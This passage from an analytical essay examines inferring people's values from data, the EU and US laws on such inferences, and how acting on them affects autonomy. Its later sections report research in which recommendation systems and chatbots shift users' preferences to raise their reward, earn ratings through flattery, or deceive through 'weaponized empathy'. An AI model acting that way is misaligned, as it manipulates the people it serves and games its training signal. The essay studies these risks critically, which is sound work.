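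All 18 participants lived in the United States. They tended to be young, 15 used language models every day, and on average they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. The study required a substantial chat history, which excluded anyone wary enough to avoid ChatGPT. The average comfort rating of 4 is therefore probably higher than it would be among the general public. The drop in comfort of more than a point between the platform and advertisers is more reliable, because the same people answered both questions about the same inferences.

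### When the inference is wrong

In the invented town, nearly a third of the people who fit both records sing in the choir and have nothing to do with the support group. If a data broker labels everyone who fits both records as a problem gambler, it reveals no secret about the singers, so their complaint may seem to be about libel rather than privacy.

Mühlhoff argues that an inference's accuracy is irrelevant, because what matters is how people may be treated as a result. A lender that turns away problem gamblers will also turn away the singers mistaken for them. Correcting the mistake intrudes on a singer's privacy more directly, because she has to tell the lender where she spends her Tuesday evenings and perhaps explain her betting, neither of which she would otherwise have had to discuss.

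Monteiro and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with wrong inferences far more often than with correct ones. Their figures imply that about 34 of the 215 inferences were inaccurate, and participants were uncomfortable with 22 of these (65%), compared with 15 of the 166 accurate ones (9%). In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advert that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request.

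Some of this discomfort may have been ordinary annoyance at a mistake. Still, it suggests that a profile doesn't become more invasive simply by becoming more accurate. Better inferences would remove many of these complaints, but not that of the participant who didn't want a system to draw conclusions about gender identity at all.

### How profiling changes behaviour

People who know that a system is learning from them may act differently. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe a strategic user as someone who chooses her responses $B_t$ to a series of recommendations $Z_t$ so as to maximise

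$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right],$$

where *U* is how much she enjoys each one and *T* is the number of recommendations she is thinking about. If *T* is 1, she simply does what she enjoys most now. If it is larger, she may skip a song she likes because she doesn't want fifty more like it.

The researchers tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. The researchers also told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the data would help to learn people's musical preferences. These two groups differed on almost every measure of behaviour.

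In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like, browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

Values are harder to infer when people change their behaviour to influence an algorithm. If Noreen skips hymns at work to keep them out of her recommendations, a system may infer that she dislikes them. Inverse reinforcement learning could account for this because it considers the later consequences of an action, but only if the system also had an accurate model of what Noreen believed about the algorithm.

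Job applicants adapt too. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them, because they believe that AI values analytical qualities. The research comprised twelve studies with 13,342 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*. In the same article, de Bellis says that "our humanity is lost" in the process, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from how applicants describe themselves. A more modest worry is that an employer who screens applicants for their values will partly measure their beliefs about what AI values.

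Everyone in the music experiment knew that the player was recording them, and they differed only in which behaviour they believed counted, so the figure of 1.9 does not measure the effect of being watched. Pressing a button also takes almost no effort. Neither group of researchers tested whether people give up things that matter to them, such as going to church or to a support group, for fear of what a system might conclude. That effect could well be smaller, because people would have to give up more, but it would do more harm.

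### Does a private profile harm anyone?

People often like to be understood, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants give this some support. One compared the tool to a journal and said it showed him patterns he would have missed in his chat logs. Comfort also rose with usefulness (a correlation of 0.61), and several participants said they would put up with some unease in return for better help. A defender of profiling could add that a profile nobody else sees does no harm.

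But these people had agreed to look at their profiles, and the researchers collected only the inferences that participants chose to share. Their reactions are evidence that people like seeing what a system has inferred about them, but much weaker evidence that people would welcome a profile they never see, especially since the participants were less comfortable when asked about advertisers.

Whether a private profile is harmless depends on who holds it. If Noreen's profile stays on her own phone and only she uses it, the defence is mostly right. No information reaches anyone new, so there is little to object to under contextual integrity. The profile might still upset her. An inference about one participant's perseverance while caring for someone brought back memories of a hard time.

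A betting company that holds the profile can harm Noreen even if no employee ever reads it, because software can use the profile to decide when to send her offers. Barocas and Nissenbaum make a similar point about companies that identify customers by a code instead of a name. The code makes it harder for a stranger to find Noreen and confront her with embarrassing facts, but it doesn't change how the company treats her. CLPR's *Privacy Theory 101*, an introduction to the work of the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, explains her view that people should be able to challenge what such systems conclude about them. Noreen can't do this because she doesn't know the profile exists.

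A company might also store a profile without using it. That does Noreen no harm for the moment, but Nissenbaum observes that nearly all privacy policies let a company pass its data to whoever buys the company. If another firm bought the supermarket, it could start using the supermarket's guess about Noreen's values.

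## How the law treats inferred beliefs

If Noreen writes on a form that she is a Christian, European law protects her answer as sensitive data. A company could also guess her religion from her Bible app without asking her. Whether the law treats such a guess like a statement depends on where she lives, who holds the guess, and whether it concerns a belief or only a value.

### The European rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, interests, behaviour or movements. Turning Noreen's records into a value profile fits that definition. In 2017, EU regulators took the view that profiling creates "new" personal data that the person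 never provided, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling*. Noreen can therefore ask to see what was inferred about her and to have it corrected.

Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data concerning health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The two exceptions most useful to businesses are that the person has given explicit consent and that she has "manifestly made public" the data herself. A company's legitimate interests can justify ordinary processing under Article 6, but they are not on Article 9's list.

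The text does not specify whether data can "reveal" a belief that has to be deduced. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data, because the protection would lose its effect if it excluded facts that data reveal indirectly.

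Article 9 uses "revealing" for beliefs but "concerning" for health and sexual orientation. The court gave both terms the wider reading, although "concerning" might seem to require a more direct link. This part of the case favours Noreen in particular, because deduced religious beliefs would have been covered even if the court had read "concerning" more narrowly.

A year later the court applied the rule to browsing. Germany's competition authority had objected to how Meta combined Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps. In C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a visit may sometimes reveal sensitive information even if the visitor types nothing. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data did so. The prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct or the company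 was looking for it. Choir singers whom a broker mistakes for members of the gambling group would therefore have the same protection as the members.

According to the ruling reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), visiting a website does not make the visit public. Clicking "Like" makes that information public only if the user has explicitly chosen, with full knowledge of the settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

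The next case concerned purchases from a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him for not asking customers to consent to the use of their health data. The referring court asked whether such orders counted as health data, since customers might be buying for someone else. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (*Lindenapotheke*), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) ruled that they did, even though the medicines were intended for the customer only with "a certain degree of probability". The seller must therefore ask for explicit consent.

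Announcing a belief doesn't give companies permission to look for more evidence of it either. In C-446/21, decided the same day, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation to personalise adverts. The law firm Chrysostomides reports in *Data Protection* (2024) that a social network also may not use everything it has collected for advertising without limits on time or type of data. So if Noreen tells a meeting that she is a Christian, a platform still can't search her app history for confirmation.

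### Which guesses count

None of these judgments sets a minimum probability. A commentary on the Meta ruling, *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, criticises the court for giving little guidance on when browsing data become sensitive. This matters because nearly any record slightly changes the odds that someone follows a particular religion. If every such record were sensitive, almost every website would need explicit consent for almost everything.

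The pharmacy case suggests a narrower test, because an order links a named person to a product with a known medical use. Using a Bible app or stopping at a church every Sunday has a similarly obvious connection with religion, while buying lentils does not. But a court could also decide that records become sensitive when a company combines them, since the judges in the Lithuanian case noted that combining data can build up a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

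The other difficulty is that many values are not beliefs in the legal sense. The GDPR does not define "philosophical belief". The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held in *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982) that convictions must reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". In *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), a British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a philosophical belief under equality law. Noreen's concern for animals might qualify if it governs how she lives. A taste for excitement would not, so a high score for stimulation is probably ordinary personal data.

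A score for purity is harder to classify. It measures a moral concern that many atheists share, but the strongest sign of it in Kalimeri and colleagues' phone data was a Bible app. A company that holds both the score and the reasons for it might well hold data that reveal religion.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9's protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, and so largely undone the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped this change from its final proposal, which relieved the chair of the European Data Protection Board (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

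The proposal is not yet law, so Article 9 and the rulings on it still stand. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online tracking proposed in Parliament.

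Two of the proposed changes could still matter to Noreen. One would treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says that this would make such processing automatically lawful and calls the change a "digital expropriation". That claim overstates the effect on religious beliefs, because a legitimate interest satisfies Article 6 but not Article 9. The concern is better founded for ordinary values. A company could use AI, without asking Noreen, to infer that she values pleasure, although she would keep her existing right to object.

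The other is an exception to Article 9 itself, for sensitive data that remain in an AI system even though its operator did not aim to process them. The exception is subject to safeguards, according to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU. A broker that sorts people by religion could not use it, but the operator of a general recommendation system that picked up Noreen's Bible reading along with everything else perhaps could. Under the Meta ruling, the company's aim is irrelevant, so the exception would reduce her protection if it survived the negotiations.

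The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft removed that change.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their use. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals and infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, race, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Behavioural characteristics can include the way a person walks or the rhythm of their typing, but not the websites they visit or what they buy. The ban would therefore cover a system that guessed someone's religion from their face, but not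 from their browsing or grocery orders.

A separate ban covers manipulation, whatever data the system uses. It has several conditions:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

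The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

A betting company that sends Noreen offers at midnight might meet the last two conditions of the manipulation ban. Its lawyers would say that an offer is ordinary advertising and that she can read and understand it. The case against the company would be stronger if its system had learned to target people who were trying to stop gambling, but a regulator would still have to prove that the offers affected her decisions.

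Article 5's ban on social scoring may come closer to addressing the problem. It covers scores based on people's social behaviour over time, or on their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, when the scores lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated social context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The reference to unrelated contexts resembles contextual integrity. A landlord who rejected Noreen because of a score built from her church visits and shopping might break this rule.

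Amendments in 2026 kept the Act's main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval in June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Places of worship in American cases

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has applied this test to companies that sell phone location data.

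| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kochava (sued in 2022) | It sold location data that buyers could use to trace people to places of worship, clinics and shelters | A judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 but let an amended one proceed in February 2024 |
| X-Mode, later Outlogic (2024) | It sold raw location data without removing sensitive places, and sorted people by sensitive characteristics for marketing | A settlement barred it from selling or sharing sensitive location data |
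| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel (2024) | Gravy sold lists of people linked to places of worship, and sold inferred characteristics such as religious viewpoints | A settlement, final in January 2025, barred them from selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, except in limited national security and law enforcement cases |

The Gravy complaint is closest to Noreen's situation because it treats selling an inferred religious viewpoint as a separate wrong from selling the coordinates. But the two settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and no court ruled on whether their conduct was illegal.

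The Kochava rulings decided whether the case could go ahead, not whether the company broke the law. In the first, the judge thought the alleged intrusion less severe partly because buyers would have to infer what a visit meant, and such inferences are often unreliable. The Court of Justice has taken nearly the opposite view, that an inference's accuracy doesn't affect whether Article 9 applies. The difference is understandable because the American test concerns injury, but under that test a company could defend itself by pointing out how poor its guesses are.

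The X-Mode order lists religious organisations among its sensitive locations, so it would cover Noreen's Tuesday stop at the church hall. Because the order protects the place, no one has to decide whether she was there for the choir, the food bank or the gambling group.

### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences drawn to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. That describes a value profile almost exactly. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a business generated internally, even if it drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to disclose the algorithm that produced them.

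The Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and its protection has more gaps than the definition suggests. Noreen can tell a business to stop selling her inferred values and can ask it to correct them. But her right to deletion covers information the business collected *from* her, which appears to exclude the business's own guesses.

California's Act also classes information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs as sensitive, and lets people limit its use. But this right applies only if the business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about the person, whereas the EU's court has made purpose irrelevant.

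### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law regulates the data that goes into a system much better than the inferences that come out. They point to two European rulings. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an immigration application was not the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to correction to change his answers. It remained uncertain what legal status an inference had and what a person could do about it.

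They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

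The person could challenge the inference afterwards. Suppose a lender uses Noreen's Tuesday stops and her browsing to label her a problem gambler. In the invented town, the guess is right 69% of the time, which the lender might present as reliable enough. It would have more trouble explaining why attendance at a church hall is an acceptable basis for a loan decision. The first question therefore lets Noreen raise an objection that no accuracy test could address.

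It is also the hardest to answer consistently. "Acceptable" has no settled meaning, and regulators would in effect be deciding which facts society may reason from. Companies could object that the required explanations would expose trade secrets, an obstacle Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss. The EU's Court of Justice later partly addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

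The third question could lead to more data collection, because a company told that its inference isn't reliable enough will often find it more profitable to collect more data than to stop making the inference. A law against unreasonable inferences might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, treating the creation and sharing of information as speech.

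The rulings on Article 9 have made the proposal less necessary for religion and health. It would now be useful mainly for values that Article 9 does not cover.

### Freedom of thought

A strong enough public interest can normally override privacy rights, but not freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states limit how people *manifest* a religion or belief, but not what they think. In its General Comment 22 (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee added that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

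In his 2021 report *Freedom of Thought*, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, set out four proposed attributes of the right to freedom of thought: freedom not to disclose one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from having them impermissibly altered, and an environment that enables people to think freely. He also asked UN bodies to clarify the right's scope, which courts have rarely had to define.

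The lawyer Susie Alegre argues in *Freedom to Think* (2022) that systems which infer people's thoughts from their data threaten the right to freedom of thought, even when the inferences are wrong. If a government may not force someone to reveal their beliefs, it seems odd that it may infer those beliefs from their phone and act on them. European human rights law gives this objection some support. In *Alexandridis v Greece* (2008), a lawyer had to reveal that he was not an Orthodox Christian when he took his oath of office. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not oblige people to act in a way that allows others to infer whether they hold religious beliefs.

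Yet people routinely infer each other's thoughts. A friend who sees Noreen leave church and concludes that she is religious has not violated her human rights. If every such inference infringed the right, a doctor would be prohibited from noticing that a patient was afraid, because the right is absolute and no benefit can justify infringing it. *Alexandridis* also involved compulsion, whereas Noreen installs a Bible app by choice.

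A narrower version of Alegre's position is easier to defend. Penalising someone for an inferred belief resembles punishing a thought, and a state that makes people carry a tracking device to receive a service comes close to compelling them to disclose their beliefs. Inferring a belief without acting on it looks more like a matter for privacy law, where courts can weigh competing interests. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than companies, so Noreen would usually need a statute to bring a claim against a data broker.

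### Which rules reach Noreen's profile

| Profile | In the EU | In California, if the business is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's guess that she is a Christian | Article 9 applies, so the broker will normally need explicit consent | She can see it, correct it and stop its sale, and can limit its use if the purpose is to infer her characteristics |
| A betting company's guess that she attends a group for gamblers | Probably health data, so Article 9 applies | Probably health information, with the same rights |
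| A supermarket's guess that she cares about animals | Ordinary personal data, unless it reveals a philosophical belief | She can see it, correct it and stop its sale |
| A score for how much she values pleasure | Ordinary personal data | The same |
| Average values for her town | Outside the GDPR if nobody is identifiable | Outside the Act if nobody is identifiable |
| A profile she makes and keeps on her own phone | Outside the GDPR, as a purely personal activity | Outside the Act, since no business holds it |

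The second row is likely but not certain. The World Health Organization classifies gambling disorder as a disease, and the court in *Lindenapotheke* interpreted health data broadly, but no ruling described here concerns a support group.

If a European lender automatically rejected Noreen because of the guess about gambling, Article 22 would also apply. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A firm that sold such ratings therefore couldn't avoid the rule by leaving the final refusal to the lender.

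These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know who holds their profile. In the EU, Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that obtains personal data about someone from another source to tell that person, usually within a month. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and a broker with millions of profiles is likely to invoke that exception.

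## How acting on inferred values affects autonomy

Suppose that an animal charity buys the supermarket's guess about Noreen and writes to her about a rescue shelter, trying to influence one choice. A video app starts from a similar guess and shows her clips that gradually change what she enjoys and the values behind her choices. Years later, when she is unconscious in hospital, the hospital chooses her treatment for her, based on a program's prediction of what she would have wanted.

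### When influence becomes manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion openly offers her reasons, and coercion takes away her acceptable options in a way she can see, but a manipulated person thinks the decision was entirely her own.

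A betting company's midnight offer fits this definition. Noreen can read the offer, but she can't see that the company sent it at midnight because that is when she finds it hardest to refuse. The charity's letter is a less clear case. The charity hides its reason for choosing her, but caring about animals isn't a weakness. If she found out, she might be annoyed and still donate. She could complain about her privacy, but she would have only a weak case that the charity manipulated her.

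The philosopher Michael Klenk objects, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), that manipulation can also happen in the open. A relative who uses guilt to get his way may not bother to disguise it. Klenk thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence helps the other person see what reasons she has. His account deals better with software that learns which hour brings in the most bets, since the people at the company may not have meant to hide anything or exploit anyone.

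### How much tailoring adds

Researchers have partly tested how much a value profile helps a persuader. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reports three experiments on Facebook. In the largest, a beauty retailer's adverts reached about 3.1 million women whose Likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. Adverts that matched a woman's presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to lead to a purchase as adverts that clashed with it. There were only 390 purchases in all, so the rates were roughly 15 and 10 purchases per 100,000 women.

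Even that may be too generous. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software chose which women in each audience saw which advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways. This experiment also had no neutral advert, so it can't separate the benefit of a matched advert from the harm of a mismatched one.

Language models have since made it easy to write a different message for every person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of moving towards its view were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it.

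*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% figure as evidence for the "decisive role of personalization". But that figure compares GPT-4, which had personal information, with humans who did not, so it combines the effect of the information with any difference between GPT-4 and humans. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

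A much larger trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), isolated the effect of tailoring. In the trial, 76,977 British adults talked to language models about politics for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a set of political statements on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring: putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included such information along with nine demographic and political facts, or using all of it to pick the most promising of several replies.

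On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about a twentieth. Moral reframing, in which the persuader recasts an argument to suit the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. A value profile ought to be most useful for exactly this strategy. (The models didn't have questionnaire scores for participants' values, however, so a good profile might have helped.)

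Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, over five times as much as tailoring. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. On this evidence, fluent false claims threaten people's ability to make up their own minds about politics more than a model's knowledge of their values does.

The benefits of tailoring may be easier to detect in one-off messages than in conversation, where people explain their views as they talk and any model can adapt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short appeals for cancer charities in two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some appeals written for their own group, some for no particular group and some for people unlike them. An older, right-wing,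 religious man, for example, might see appeals written for young, left-wing, non-religious women. Participants could then divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

Tailored appeals did better than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. In the first, tailoring an appeal to the wrong group made it less effective.

That penalty matters to anyone working from inferred values, because the inferences are so often wrong. Say that a correct guess gains a charity *g* and a wrong one costs it *l*, both compared with a generic letter. If 62% of guesses are right, as in the earlier estimate for purity, tailoring pays only when

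$$0.62\,g>0.38\,l,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g>0.61\,l.$$

A charity that gains 5p from a good match and loses 10p from a bad one would do better to send everyone the same letter. The mistakes in the experiment got nearly everything about the person wrong, and real mistakes would usually be milder.

Yun and colleagues warn of a subtler kind of influence, "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses an appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. Their participants' reactions showed that a chatbot can appear to understand people, but it is less clear whether this changes what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Those participants talked only briefly with an unfamiliar chatbot, and a companion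 chatbot that someone talks to every day for years may have more influence.

### A loop that changes its own evidence

The charity writes once, but a recommendation system repeats a cycle:

1. It infers what Noreen likes from what she has watched.
2. It serves more of the same.
3. It observes what she does with the new selection.
4. It infers her tastes again, from behaviour that it helped to produce.

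This can go wrong even if Noreen's preferences never change. Suppose she is equally likely to open a choir recording and a political argument. If the app shows her six arguments for every four choir recordings, about 60% of the clips she opens will be arguments. An app that only counts openings will infer that she prefers arguments and keep showing her more of them. Its designer can correct this by dividing the number of clips of each kind she opens by the number she was shown.

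The correction doesn't help if the arguments change what Noreen values. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. An opinion about a policy is presumably easier to shift than a value, but these conversations were also short. If months of political clips give Noreen a taste for them, the app will measure that taste correctly, but it will also have created it.

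### Which Noreen should the app satisfy?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why telling a system to satisfy a person's preferences isn't enough. The usual approach scores the system's actions with one fixed reward function *R*. The paper instead uses $R_\theta$, where θ stands for everything about the person that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

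In one example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates being shown them at -100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the app adds up the ratings Bob gives each day, the total is -100 after the first day, zero after the second and positive from the third, so the app always converts him.

The numbers don't have to be so extreme. Suppose that each day the app shows Noreen either choirs, which she rates at 6, or arguments, which she rates at -2. After five days of arguments, her taste changes, and she rates arguments at 8 and choirs at 1. The table gives the total for 30 days.

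| Ratings used to score the month | Only choirs | Only arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Those she gives each day | 180 | 190 |
| Those she would give at the end of the month | 180 | 240 |
| Those of the original Noreen | 180 | -60 |
| Those of the Noreen whom the arguments would produce | 30 | 240 |

By the first row, changing her taste scores better than serving it. The first and third rows correspond to

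$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is what the app shows on day *t*. The formulas differ only in whether θ is her state that day or her state at the start, but they recommend opposite things.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly use the first row, because each click reflects the person's state when she clicks. They compare the second row to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the reader or sounding authoritative.

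How far ahead the app plans also matters. Over three weeks, choirs would score higher, by 126 to 118. But Carroll and colleagues prove that in a broad class of two-taste cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's taste whenever her average rating afterwards would exceed the best she could get without the change. Noreen's average would rise from 6 a day to 8. Making systems plan less far ahead isn't a reliable fix, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the platform trust later.

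If the app offered guitar lessons instead of political arguments, and the lessons were tedious for five days and then a pleasure, all the numbers would stay the same, but many people would now want the app to persist. Carroll and colleagues also find that changing the story can reverse people's intuitions about an example while the mathematics stays fixed. The guitar lessons differ from the arguments in whether Noreen knows that the app is trying to change her, whether she can stop it, and whether she would accept its methods if she thought about them. The scores include none of these differences, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to represent what people think about changes to their own preferences.

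Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. If having no app scores zero, this objective rules out a month of nothing but arguments, because the original Noreen would give it -60. In Bob's case, it rules out everything except leaving him alone. They worry that it will often be too restrictive.

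The test can also be too permissive. A month with 22 days of arguments and eight of choirs would pass, because Noreen would rate it at (8 × 6) - (22 × 2) = 4 by her original taste. She would be barely better off than without the app, which would still have changed her taste.

### Fixing people in their present values

A designer worried about changing people's values could score every outcome by the values people started with, as in the third row of the table. Carroll and colleagues call the main danger of this "reward lock-in". If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first measures his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to draw him back if he starts to lose those beliefs. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same content.

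A system that gives advice could do something similar more gently. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adjust a language model's advice to a stored profile of Schwartz's 19 values, which they take from a questionnaire and treat as stable. For each question, the system gives every value *v* a score

$$s_v=u_v\times r_v,$$

where $u_v$ is how far the value stands above or below the person's own average, and $r_v$ is its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). The model then bases its advice on the two values with the highest scores. The instructions also list relevant values that matter little to the person, so that it gives them less weight.

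Suppose Noreen asks whether to take a job in another city or stay near her family.

| Value | Her profile ($u_v$) | Relevance ($r_v$) | Score ($s_v$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tradition | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Self-direction | -0.4 | 1 | -0.4 |

The advice will stress family and custom and play down independence. A friend who knew Noreen well might say the same. But if she is asking because she has begun to wonder whether she has undervalued her independence, the advice will discourage the change she is considering. This would happen fairly often, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

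*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) lists this kind of lock-in among the risks of personalisation, along with filter bubbles and psychological manipulation. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable if every personalised model keeps to the same safety limits. Such limits alone wouldn't help Noreen, because advising someone to stay near her family isn't unsafe.

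But her objection to the alternative is a good one. A model that treats everyone alike also reflects values, mostly those of the people whose judgements trained it. Advice suited to an average person who doesn't exist could steer Noreen towards independence.

A profile can also help people change. Yun and colleagues' participants liked having a "third-person mirror", and the researchers think such systems could aid self-discovery. An adviser with Noreen's profile could point out that she has put her family first in all her recent decisions and ask whether she wants to do so again. This would use the same profile as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, but would support her autonomy by giving her something to examine. It works only if she feels free to disagree, which automation bias makes harder, though being able to edit the profile would help.

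### Choosing for a patient who can't

Someone who is unconscious can't examine or revise the values a machine infers about them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

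Doctors in many countries ask relatives to make a "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when the best treatment is medically unclear, though a widely cited 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found a higher overall accuracy of 68%. Relatives also find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have no relatives to ask.

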